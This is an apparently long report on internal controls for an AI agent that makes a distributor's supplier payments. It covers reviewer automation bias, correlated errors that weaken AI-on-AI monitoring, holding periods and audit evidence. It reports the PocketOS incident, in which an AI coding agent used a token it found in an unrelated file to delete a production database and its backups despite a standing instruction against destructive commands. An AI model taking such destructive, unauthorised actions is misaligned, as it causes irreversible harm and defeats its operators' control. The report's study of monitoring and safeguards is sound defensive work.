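*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

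Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

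None of these experiments tested accountants reviewing an agent's payments, so the distributor can't take a detection rate directly from them. Experience probably helps, particularly with rule violations, but the radiologists' results are a good reason not to assume a rate close to 100%. As with the manual reconciliation, the controller can reduce the risk by working from the original documents before looking at what the agent did.

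### What happened to review at one software company

The distributor's agent will probably handle more work over time, but the controller will still have an hour to review it. Software companies have already faced a similar problem, because programmers using AI can write code faster than their colleagues can check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

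The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, and automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

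The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers' capacity for detailed review seems to have hardly grown, and most of the extra work got a quick approval. A count of approvals would not have shown this. If the distributor's controller spent the same hour each day approving 60 payments instead of 30, the record would look better even though each payment got half the attention.

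He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Some of the lost review may also not have been catching much.

The volume of work seems to affect review more than whether AI produced it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, people were no less likely to review the AI-written ones and wrote about 9% more comments on them. In a separate analysis of public AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests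 that a few very productive contributors account for much of it.

An agent's work can get even less review where no employer requires it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests they examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received no review (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*). Automated tools that review the agent's work don't necessarily save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that human maintainers had about 14% more comments to read per pull request after a project adopted one.

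Payments may be easier to review than code because they are more repetitive and each has an order, an invoice and a bank account to compare, so a controller can judge one in two minutes. But a bad payment is usually harder to undo than a bad code change, since the distributor may never recover money it has sent to a fraudster. Accountants also work under rules that require evidence of review. These rules may prevent some of the decline that He and colleagues saw, or they may just produce more signatures without more careful review.

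### How much review is worth paying for?

The distributor can spend more than one hour a day on review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple way to decide how much checking is worthwhile. In its example, checking every line of a document takes 27 minutes, and a missed error takes up 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%.

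Reading all 400 payments would cost the distributor about $133,000 a year. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, the agent misdirects or overpays up to $750,000 a year. Reviewers who noticed 77% of the errors would catch about $578,000 of that. Reading every payment would pay for itself if the company would otherwise permanently lose more than about 23% of that $578,000. If reviewers noticed only 31% of the errors, the break-even share would rise to about 57% of the smaller amount they caught.

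Honest suppliers usually return duplicate payments, while fraudsters don't, so the answer depends heavily on whether duplicate or fraudulent payments are more common. It also assumes that someone could read payments all day without becoming less careful. Since reviewing exception reports finds more errors per hour, the company should probably spend any extra hours investigating exceptions before it pays anyone to read every payment.

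The calculation also needs a realistic error rate. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers who were told that 3% of documents contained errors, when the true figure was 30%, looked up about seven fewer items per document. A controller who believed a supplier's claim of 99.9% accuracy might well check less too, though the experiment didn't test people. Even knowing a system's true accuracy may not be enough to plan the review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A likely reason is that some systems are better than others at identifying the cases they may have got wrong.

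For 400 payments a day, those shares would mean reading 157 or 118 payments, which would take about five or four hours respectively. The tasks were different and payments may need less review, but the distributor would have to test its own agent to find out. A random sample is the test that takes the least time, so the controller should keep some time for it even when the exception report could fill the whole hour.

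## Can a second AI system be the independent reviewer?

The controller cannot read 400 payments in the hour available, but a second AI system could read all of them. It could compare each invoice with the order, the contract and the vendor record before the payment run, and pass only the doubtful payments to the controller. The more often both systems get the same payments wrong, the less this would help.

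COSO's guidance is open to using one AI system to review another. Emett writes that "GenAI can help govern GenAI" and lists "multi-model validation" among five ways to control AI output, alongside human review, performance tests, monitoring with data analytics and validation by outsiders. Multi-model validation means comparing outputs across independent AI models or with the output of a fixed algorithm. KPMG describes such methods as "evolving testing approaches", which suggests that auditors have few established methods to follow.

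AI models are fairly good at checking work against a stated requirement. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a piece of AI-written work met a single requirement. They scored the models out of 100, giving equal weight to requirements that the work met and those it didn't. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7, against a human reference score of 94.5. On long records of programming work, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4, against 90.5 for people.

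If the distributor's reviewer misjudged 5.3% of correct payments and 5.3% of incorrect ones, it would catch about 95% of the agent's errors. But it would also flag about 21 correct payments a day, and the controller has time to investigate only about six.

### When both systems make the same mistake

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) sets out the main objection. The different perspectives of people in a team act as a natural check, whereas a flaw in a model that several agents share can affect all of them at once. KPMG also warns that an agent may rationalise another agent's wrong output, or rely on it because checking it is not part of the task. The distributor can solve the second problem by making checking the reviewer's whole task, but this doesn't remove a flaw the two systems share.

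Two systems' errors are independent if knowing that one has got an item wrong doesn't change the chance that the other has got it wrong too. The share of all payments that are wrong and get past the reviewer is:

agent's error rate × share of those errors that the reviewer misses

Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, four times the rate in the sampling examples. If the reviewer misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of all payments are wrong and undetected. If it misses 60% because it shares the agent's weaknesses, 1.2% of all payments are wrong and undetected.

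| | Reviewer misses 10% of errors | Reviewer misses 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments a day | 8 | 8 |
| Undetected a day | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Undetected a year | 200 | 1,200 |
| Value at $1,500 each | $300,000 | $1.8 million |

The distributor's materiality threshold of $900,000 lies between the two totals. The total would stay below it only if the reviewer missed fewer than 30% of the agent's errors.

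A vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough to determine which column applies. A reviewer could misjudge only 10% of payments in a general test and still miss 60% of this agent's errors, because the same payments can mislead both systems.

Suppose the reviewer misses every error that has a cause it shares with the agent, and 10% of the rest. If s is the share of errors with a shared cause, the reviewer misses:

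s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

For this to equal 60%, s must be about 56%. A better reviewer that caught every error without a shared cause would reduce the share missed only from 60% to 56%. To get below 30% with the original reviewer, the company would have to cut errors with shared causes to about 22% of all errors. It would therefore gain far more from removing shared causes than from using a more accurate reviewer.

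### How often do different models fail together?

Buying the reviewer from another vendor may reduce the errors it shares with the agent, but is unlikely to remove them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

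This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of errors that a reviewer would miss. Given this result, the reviewer could work out the correct amount and recipient before seeing the agent's answer. Any difference between the two answers would then prompt someone to investigate, so an error would get through only if both systems gave the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models. A cheap reviewer that is less accurate than the agent could therefore flag payments that the agent got right.

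Current models also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one of these models was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time.

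The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

By this measure, three models with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much separate information as 1.4 independent ones. The measure doesn't predict how accurate a vote would be, but voting also improved accuracy only slightly. The three models averaged 92% alone, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

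Among the study's six leading models, pairs from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small, freely available one gave only 0.07. However, the small models were right just 66% of the time, which is too low for their independence to help much. At that accuracy, a reviewer would miss more than 40% of a leading model's errors and wrongly flag about a third of its correct answers, or nearly 130 of the distributor's payments a day.

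Using another vendor's model made slightly more difference in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), where the average error correlation in a pool of 15 models was 0.53 within a vendor's family and 0.46 across families. Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. Seventeen is a small number for estimating a rate, but the result shows that adding more AI reviewers can't catch an error that misleads all of them.

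*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between GPT-4o's and Claude's scores for the correctness of database queries, and interprets it more optimistically, as a sign that the models make different errors. The correlation is close to Hossain and colleagues' 0.42, although it measures agreement in scores, which includes cases where both models are right. Both interpretations are reasonable. A second model adds some information, but much less than a fully independent reviewer would.

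None of these studies tested invoices. Multiple-choice questions and maths problems are often hard to solve, whereas many payment errors come from missing information. Still, the distributor should plan on a miss rate nearer 60% than 10% until it has tested its own reviewer.

### Does a model go easy on its own work?

The easiest second reviewer to set up is the same model with a new login and instructions to check payments, but it might repeat its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. The models judged answers already known to be wrong, and the study reports that they were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. They weren't told which model had written each answer, so open favouritism is an unlikely explanation. A model may find its own wrong answer convincing for the same reasons it gave that answer.

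Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models defend their own drafts. They gave models drafts that broke a checkable instruction, along with an edit that a program had confirmed would fix the fault. Models from four families rejected these edits about as often when they had written the draft as when they were seeing it for the first time. However, the distributor's reviewer would have to find errors, which is harder than accepting a correction.

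Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested that harder task. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Opus, in a fresh session, and models from other vendors then reviewed the work. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a single review by Opus. One review by each of the two models found 56.7% of the errors in total, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better than Opus.

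The result only weakly supports using different models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer. Song also excluded one run of uncertain origin and could not verify the rest of the original model's records. The test is less useful to the distributor because Song planted the errors instead of using mistakes Claude had made, so a same-model reviewer had little chance to repeat its own mistakes.

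A review by the same model can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a reviewer can concentrate on one claim, look up evidence that the first attempt left out, and use a checklist built from earlier failures. The reviewer can also compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ. At the distributor, an agent processing an invoice might never open the supplier's contract. The same model, assigned only to check freight charges against contracts, would read the contract and could find an error that the agent missed.

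### Four reviewers and what each shares with the agent

The distributor could choose the same model under another identity, another vendor's model, a fixed-rule program or a person.

| Reviewer | Shared model weaknesses | Other things it may share with the agent | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new login | All of them | Data, instructions, administrator | Errors of judgement that the model would repeat |
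| Another vendor's model | Probably many | Data, instructions, administrator | Cases that mislead most AI models |
| Fixed-rule program | None | Data, the policy behind its rules, administrator | Any fault without a rule |
| Person | None | Data, company policy, manager | Errors in payments the person doesn't read, and plausible errors in those they do |

The middle column matters because two systems can share a great deal without the company noticing. If the agent has replaced a supplier's bank account with a fraudster's in the vendor record, all four reviewers would approve the payment if they checked it against that record. To catch the fraud, any of them could instead use a list of accounts that staff have confirmed by telephone and the agent can't edit. A fixed program could make this comparison for every payment at almost no cost.

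Faulty instructions can make a second model fail just as easily. An administrator who wrongly believes that contracts allow separate freight charges might tell the agent to accept them, then copy the same wording into the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer would then miss nearly all of these errors, however accurate it is in general, even if its model came from another vendor. Someone other than the agent's administrator should write the reviewer's instructions, working from the contracts and the company's policy.

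That person should also administer the reviewer. An administrator who can change both systems can loosen the agent's limits and the check on them in a single decision. KPMG asks companies whether their agents have their own user accounts or run under a shared one. The reviewer needs its own account, with permission to read the evidence and hold a payment but not to edit vendor records or release money. Being able to hold payments gives it something like the authority that *AS 2201* requires a human reviewer to have.

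A checking feature inside the agent's own software is harder to separate in this way. The Tennessee Society of CPAs' article *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* says that a generative AI application offers no independent way to verify its outputs within its own functions. A company buying a "reviewer agent" from the same supplier should ask which model it uses, which records it reads and who can change its settings.

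A fixed program is the best choice for any check the company can define exactly, such as whether an invoice number has appeared before. It's less useful for deciding whether "handling" in a contract means the same as "delivery" on an invoice. A second AI model can attempt that kind of judgement for all 400 payments, which neither the program nor the controller can do.

People share fewer of the agent's weaknesses than a second AI system does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting the outcomes of 568 questions. It cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. These figures are for forecasting rather than bookkeeping, and the human figure compares people with other people, so they don't measure how often a controller would miss an AI agent's errors.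 Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a more direct reason to expect a difference in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which says that language models are unreliable in different ways from people. For example, models invent answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording.

The distributor could sensibly have a fixed program check bank accounts, duplicates and quantities, and have another vendor's model compare invoices with contracts. The controller would investigate any payment that either flags and also read some that both have cleared.

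### Checking the reviewer

Emett notes that "monitoring systems themselves need monitoring" and gives the example of a system that used generative AI to find duplicate vendor records. It stopped finding matches when staff added new vendors in a local currency format. The system's owner fixed this by first converting all currency fields to one format. Until then, someone could easily have taken the lack of alarms to mean that there were no duplicates.

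Tests with known errors can reveal such a failure. Someone who does not administer the reviewer puts wrong payments into a test copy of the day's work and counts how many the reviewer catches. As with random samples, a reviewer that misses a share m of errors has a (1 − m)^n chance of catching all n test errors.

A reviewer that misses 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of catching five out of five, so even a short test would probably expose it. Showing that a reviewer is good takes a longer test, because one that misses 26% of errors still has a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten. If a reviewer catches 50 out of 50, the company can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 6% of errors like those in the test.

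The choice of test errors matters as much as the number. The reviewer may catch every invented error, such as a swapped digit or duplicated invoice, and still miss the errors it shares with the agent. The company should include mistakes the agent has made, which it can collect from suppliers' complaints, reconciliations and the controller's samples. Emett uses the term "backtesting" for rerunning the reviewer on old payments whose errors have since come to light.

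A test result applies only to the version tested. Emett recommends that two people control any change to a monitoring system's logic, and that rules suppressing alarms have an expiry date. An exemption for one supplier during a busy week would then lapse unless somebody renewed it. In another of Emett's examples, a company retrains the model that monitors its expenses if the model's monthly results fall below a set limit. The new version goes live only after people test it alongside the old one and both the control's owner and its reviewers approve it.

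The vendor may also change the model without any action by the distributor, so the distributor should repeat the tests after an update. KPMG suggests asking whether the system that coordinates the agents can choose a model for each task. If it can, the agent and its reviewer might end up on the same model without anyone deciding that.

Between tests, the company needs to track both false alarms and misses. False alarms are easy to count because the controller investigates each one, but misses are harder to detect, and fewer alarms can mean more misses. With eight wrong payments a day, a reviewer that missed 10% would raise about seven genuine alarms, which would take the controller more than an hour to investigate. A reviewer that missed 60% would raise only about three, so a manager who looked only at the workload might prefer the worse reviewer.

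The best evidence of what the reviewer misses comes from payments it has cleared. If the controller read 30 of these at random each day, they would read 600 in 20 working days. Those 600 would contain about one error if the reviewer missed 10% of the agent's errors, and about seven if it missed 60%. Even if the controller overlooked some of the seven, they would probably notice a problem within a month. The next step would be to look for what the two systems share, such as a wrong instruction or an overwritten vendor record, before paying for a third model.

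## How soon must a compensating control detect a problem?

A month is a long time to leave a fault in the distributor's payables agent undiscovered, because the agent makes another 400 payments every working day. The loss depends on how much money goes wrong each day and how long this continues:

exposure = value affected per day × days until detection and correction − amount recovered

Suppose a fault makes the agent send 40 payments a day, a tenth of the day's total, to the wrong accounts, and these payments add up to $60,000. If the controller checks only once a month, the fault could run for 21 working days before anyone finds it and another five before anyone corrects it. The exposure is $60,000 × 26, or $1.56 million. With a daily check and one day to correct the fault, the exposure is $60,000 × 2, or $120,000.

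| Check | Days until detection | Days to correct | Exposure if the company recovers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 21 | 5 | $1.56 million |
| Weekly | 5 | 5 | $600,000 |
| Daily | 1 | 5 | $360,000 |
| Daily | 1 | 1 | $120,000 |

The last two rows differ only in how long the correction takes. If the controller finds the fault within a day but the software company takes a week to fix it, the loss triples. The controller therefore needs the power to suspend payments the day the fault is found.

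The 21 days are a worst case, in which the fault starts just after a check. If the fault were equally likely to start on any day, the average wait would be about half as long and the average exposure about $930,000. But the table's figures hold only if the first check finds the fault, and a random sample can take weeks to reveal a rare one.

The company can also use the formula in reverse to turn the Green Book's call for faster detection into a number of days. If the owner would accept a loss of $200,000, someone has 3.3 days to find and stop a fault that loses $60,000 a day. If stopping it takes one day, that leaves a little over two days to find it. But nobody knows in advance how big a fault will be. If every payment went wrong, the agent would lose $200,000 in a third of a day, before a controller who reviews payments the next day had seen any of them.

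The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily. If the agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster in a single payment, the whole loss happens at once, and faster detection can help only by improving the chance of getting the money back.

### How long does human fraud last?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. The latest survey, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000.

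Losses were larger in frauds that lasted longer. The median loss was $40,000 for the one-third of frauds that came to light within six months and $100,000 for those that took seven to 12 months. It reached $250,000 in the third year and $1.115 million for the 5% of frauds that lasted more than five years.

These losses built up slowly compared with those an agent could cause. In billing schemes, where an employee gets the employer to pay false or inflated invoices, the median loss was $6,400 a month. At $60,000 a day, the distributor's agent would lose that much in under an hour. A monthly check that limits a dishonest clerk to a fairly small theft could be much too slow for the agent.

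ACFE also asked how each fraud first came to light. Tips accounted for 43% of cases, internal audit for 15%, management review for 13%, account reconciliation for 5%, and automated monitoring of transactions or data for 3%. The figure for monitoring is low partly because fewer than half of the organisations had proactive data monitoring in place. Even so, tips uncovered more frauds than management review, reconciliation and automated monitoring combined.

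More than half of the tips came from employees. If a company replaces its payables clerks with an agent, it loses some of the people who might have reported something odd. Customers provided 21% of tips and vendors 11%. A supplier whose money went to a fraudster will eventually complain, but one that allows 30 days for payment may not notice for a month or more.

### Do the controls explain the smaller losses?

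Organisations with management review or data monitoring had much smaller and shorter frauds than organisations without them.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
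| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

The result for codes of conduct gives reason to doubt that management review caused the 55% difference in losses. A written code can't find a false invoice, yet organisations that had one lost half as much as those that didn't. The code may have discouraged some people from stealing, but it seems more likely that organisations with a code differed from the others in several ways.

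Management review was more common in larger organisations. Of those with at least 100 employees, 79% had it, compared with 41% of smaller ones. The smaller organisations were less likely to have each of the 18 controls in the survey, so an organisation without management review probably also lacked several others, such as data monitoring or a hotline for tips. Comparing organisations with and without management review therefore can't separate its effect from the effects of those other controls.

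ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the data leave out undiscovered frauds, frauds that controls prevented and many small frauds. This selection could bias the comparison in either direction. A company with good monitoring may catch many thefts while they are still small, which lowers its typical loss even if its worst frauds cost as much as other companies' worst frauds. A company with no monitoring may have a huge fraud still running, which would not appear in the data.

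ACFE mostly says that controls are "associated with" lower losses, which is all the data can support, but in one place it says that the presence of a control reduced losses by more than a third. Management review very likely has some effect, but the distributor shouldn't use 55% as an estimate of what its own review will save.

### Can review deter an agent?

Reviewing people's work can discourage fraud as well as find it. ACFE argues that efforts to improve detection may deter employees by making them expect to be caught, but it doesn't measure this effect. Employees have reason to fear being caught, since employers in the survey dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, and 54% of cases went to law enforcement.

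An agent has no salary or reputation to protect and may not respond to the prospect of being caught. If it misreads a discount term, it will probably do so whether or not the controller plans to review the payments on Friday. Telling the agent that someone will check its work might change how some models behave, but the distributor would have to test this before relying on it.

Review can still deter the people who configure the agent, because they could lose their jobs. A manager who knows that a colleague reads every change to the agent's instructions might hesitate to tell it to accept invoices from a relative's company. The distributor should tell everyone with access to the agent's settings that someone else reviews them, and should sometimes inspect the settings without warning. Outside fraudsters are harder to deter because they may not know about the review.

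Besides deterrence, concealment and behavioural warning signs are reasons to be careful with the human figures. Only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment, and the most common way to conceal a fraud was to create false physical documents. An agent that pays the wrong account by mistake usually hasn't tried to hide it, so a reviewer might find the error much sooner than a typical fraud. But 84% of the human perpetrators showed at least one warning sign in their behaviour, most often living beyond their means, and an agent gives no such clue. The benefit of review could therefore be larger or smaller for an agent than for a dishonest employee.

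### Which acts can the company reverse?

The last part of the formula, the amount recovered, is often zero when someone has stolen the money. In ACFE's survey, 56% of organisations recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of their losses and 15% recovered everything. For other kinds of mistake, the amount recovered depends on what the agent did.

| What the agent did | How the company can reverse it | What faster detection achieves |
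|---|---|---|
| Posted a wrong ledger entry | Post a correcting entry | Someone corrects the accounts before anyone relies on them |
| Made a payment that has settled, so the recipient has the money | Ask the recipient or the banks to return it | The money is more likely to be there still |
| Deleted data | Restore a copy, if one exists | Someone can restore the copy before it expires |
| Disclosed information | It can't make the recipient forget it | The company can stop further disclosures and warn the people affected |

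The distributor could reasonably let its agent post routine ledger entries with only a later check, and use stricter controls for payments. But a ledger entry is easy to reverse only until something irreversible follows from it. If posting an invoice automatically puts it in that afternoon's payment run, the controller has a few hours to correct the entry before the invoice is paid.

The formula hardly applies to disclosed information. If the agent emails a list of suppliers' bank details to a stranger, the harm doesn't grow by a fixed amount each day, and there may be nothing to recover. The company would do better to prevent such emails than to look for them after they are sent.

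### Nine seconds at PocketOS

There may be only seconds to react. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent wiped the database and backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

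Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes an online account by Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder. During a routine task, the agent came across login details that didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete data.

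- **After nine seconds:** A single command had deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.
- **Within ten minutes:** Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive.
- **More than 30 hours later:** Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.
- **On 27 April:** Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

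This account comes from the two companies involved, which each had a reputation to protect, but they agree on the main facts. Crane noticed the problem far sooner than the distributor's controller would notice a bad payment, but the damage was already done, so a faster review after the event would have made almost no difference.

Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, according to the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and these presumably made the recovery possible. But PocketOS couldn't have counted on getting its data back. Another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026, a thread on Railway's support forum).

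Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test version of the system. The agent wrote this after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But the explanation also quotes one of the agent's standing instructions, which banned certain destructive commands unless the user asked for them. That instruction evidently didn't stop the agent from deleting the data in another way.

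### Holding periods

Railway already had a safeguard that might have helped. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which had no such delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay would also apply to deletions made through the programming interface.

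The distributor could hold payments in the same way. Suppose the agent's payments wait two working days before a separate program sends them to the bank. The days of delay then come off the days of exposure:

exposure = value affected per day × (days until detection and correction − days held) − amount recovered

If payments are held for at least as long as it takes to detect and correct a fault, no faulty payment leaves the account. With a daily check and one day to correct the fault, a two-day hold reduces the exposure from $120,000 to zero, provided the controller also cancels the payments still on hold. With a monthly check, the same hold reduces the exposure only from $1.56 million to $1.44 million, because most payments leave the account before anyone checks them.

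Holding payments for two days can turn a detective control into a preventive one. The controller reads the exception report while the payments can still be stopped, rather than the morning after they go out, when the controller can only find errors. This adds no work for the controller, and suppliers' payment terms would usually leave room for the wait.

Holding periods can delay legitimate work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another support thread, a Railway customer couldn't install a replacement service because the deleted volume was still taking up space, and the customer had no way to end the 48-hour wait early. The distributor will sometimes have an urgent payment too, so it should decide in advance who can release one early. That person should not be the agent's administrator, and the agent should have no way around the hold, such as its own bank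 login.

### Daily limits and automatic stops

A daily limit reduces the value a problem can affect each day. It is preventive for amounts above the limit but does nothing about amounts below it. The distributor would gain little from capping total payments at $700,000 a day, because misdirected payments replace genuine ones and the total stays at about $600,000.

A narrower limit would work better. The company could let the agent pay no more than $10,000 a day to bank accounts that nobody has confirmed by telephone. The agent could still pay small urgent invoices from new suppliers. If a fraudster had changed enough suppliers' bank details to redirect $60,000 a day, the limit would cut the exposure under a monthly check from $1.56 million to $260,000. The bank or a separate program would have to enforce the limit, and the limit would have to apply to the day's total so that the agent couldn't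 get around it by splitting a payment.

An automatic stop suspends the agent's work when a program detects a warning sign. Suppose the agent starts paying invoices twice, and does so 40 times over an eight-hour day. A second payment of the same amount to the same supplier may be for a repeat order, so blocking every such payment would delay many correct ones. But five in an hour would be unusual. Suspending all payments at that point would limit the duplicates to about $7,500, compared with $60,000 by the end of the day without the stop.

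The stop is a detective control for the first five duplicates and a preventive control for the rest. Its main drawback is that a false alarm could delay up to $600,000 of payments, so somebody must be available to investigate quickly. Only a person should be able to restart the payments because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it.

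An automatic stop also depends on an early warning. PocketOS never had one, because the agent's first destructive command did all the damage. For acts like that, the company needs a holding period, approval from someone else, or a login that doesn't let the agent perform them.

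## How would an auditor test compensating controls over an agent-run process?

Holding periods, spending limits and automatic stops could protect the distributor, but if it needed an audit of its internal controls, the auditor would want evidence that these measures work. The auditor would apply the ordinary tests in *AS 2201* and draw on what COSO, audit firms and regulators have published about AI. The audit is much easier if the company's checks don't depend on the agent's output, because the auditor can then concentrate on testing the checks.

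### What COSO asks for

COSO published its guidance on generative AI in February 2026. *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) explains that the guidance applies COSO's existing components of internal control to AI and doesn't propose a new governance structure. KPMG points out that the guidance is neither a formal framework nor an update to the 2013 framework, and that it doesn't list every risk or control. Deloitte also advises against treating it as a prescriptive rulebook. An auditor therefore shouldn't fail the distributor just for departing from one of COSO's examples, and following them all wouldn't guarantee a clean opinion.

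COSO sorts AI systems into eight types by what they do. The payables agent belongs to at least three, because it extracts data from invoices, processes transactions and coordinates a multi-step process. KPMG warns that a company can miss risks if it looks at each type separately. For example, the agent might correctly copy a new account number from an email and then correctly pay the account on record. It would pass a test of each step even if the email came from a fraudster.

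COSO is concerned that routing rules in agent-run workflows may create hidden conflicts between duties. Suppose the distributor's agent sends each disputed invoice to the employee named in the vendor record. If the agent filled in that name, it has chosen its own approver. COSO recommends simulating routing changes before they go live, trying unusual cases, and counting the resulting conflicts. An auditor could similarly run test invoices through the system and note who gets to approve each one.

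COSO also says a company should keep records where AI affects important areas, including the instructions given to the model, its outputs, the model version, its settings and any add-ons it used. The company should be able to show what it evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. The auditor can use these records to check whether the company separates configuration from review, by comparing who changed the agent's settings with who reviewed its payments.

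COSO describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork" and wants the amount of documentation to reflect the risk. The distributor might keep everything connected with a payment but much less about a draft reply to a supplier's question.

### When is a company relying on AI?

The amount of evidence a company needs depends partly on whether it relies on AI for a control. COSO's working definition of reliance is that "management depends on outputs generated by an AI system as part of the evidence" that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. A company that relies on AI in this way should record the model's version and settings, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. COSO says a company may need less evidence if it doesn't rely on AI.

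The distributor's controller doesn't rely on the agent when comparing the bank's own statement with the ledger, but would be relying on it if they approved payments from a list of problems the agent wrote. Similarly, if a second AI system reviews the payments and people look only at the ones it flags, they are relying on that system.

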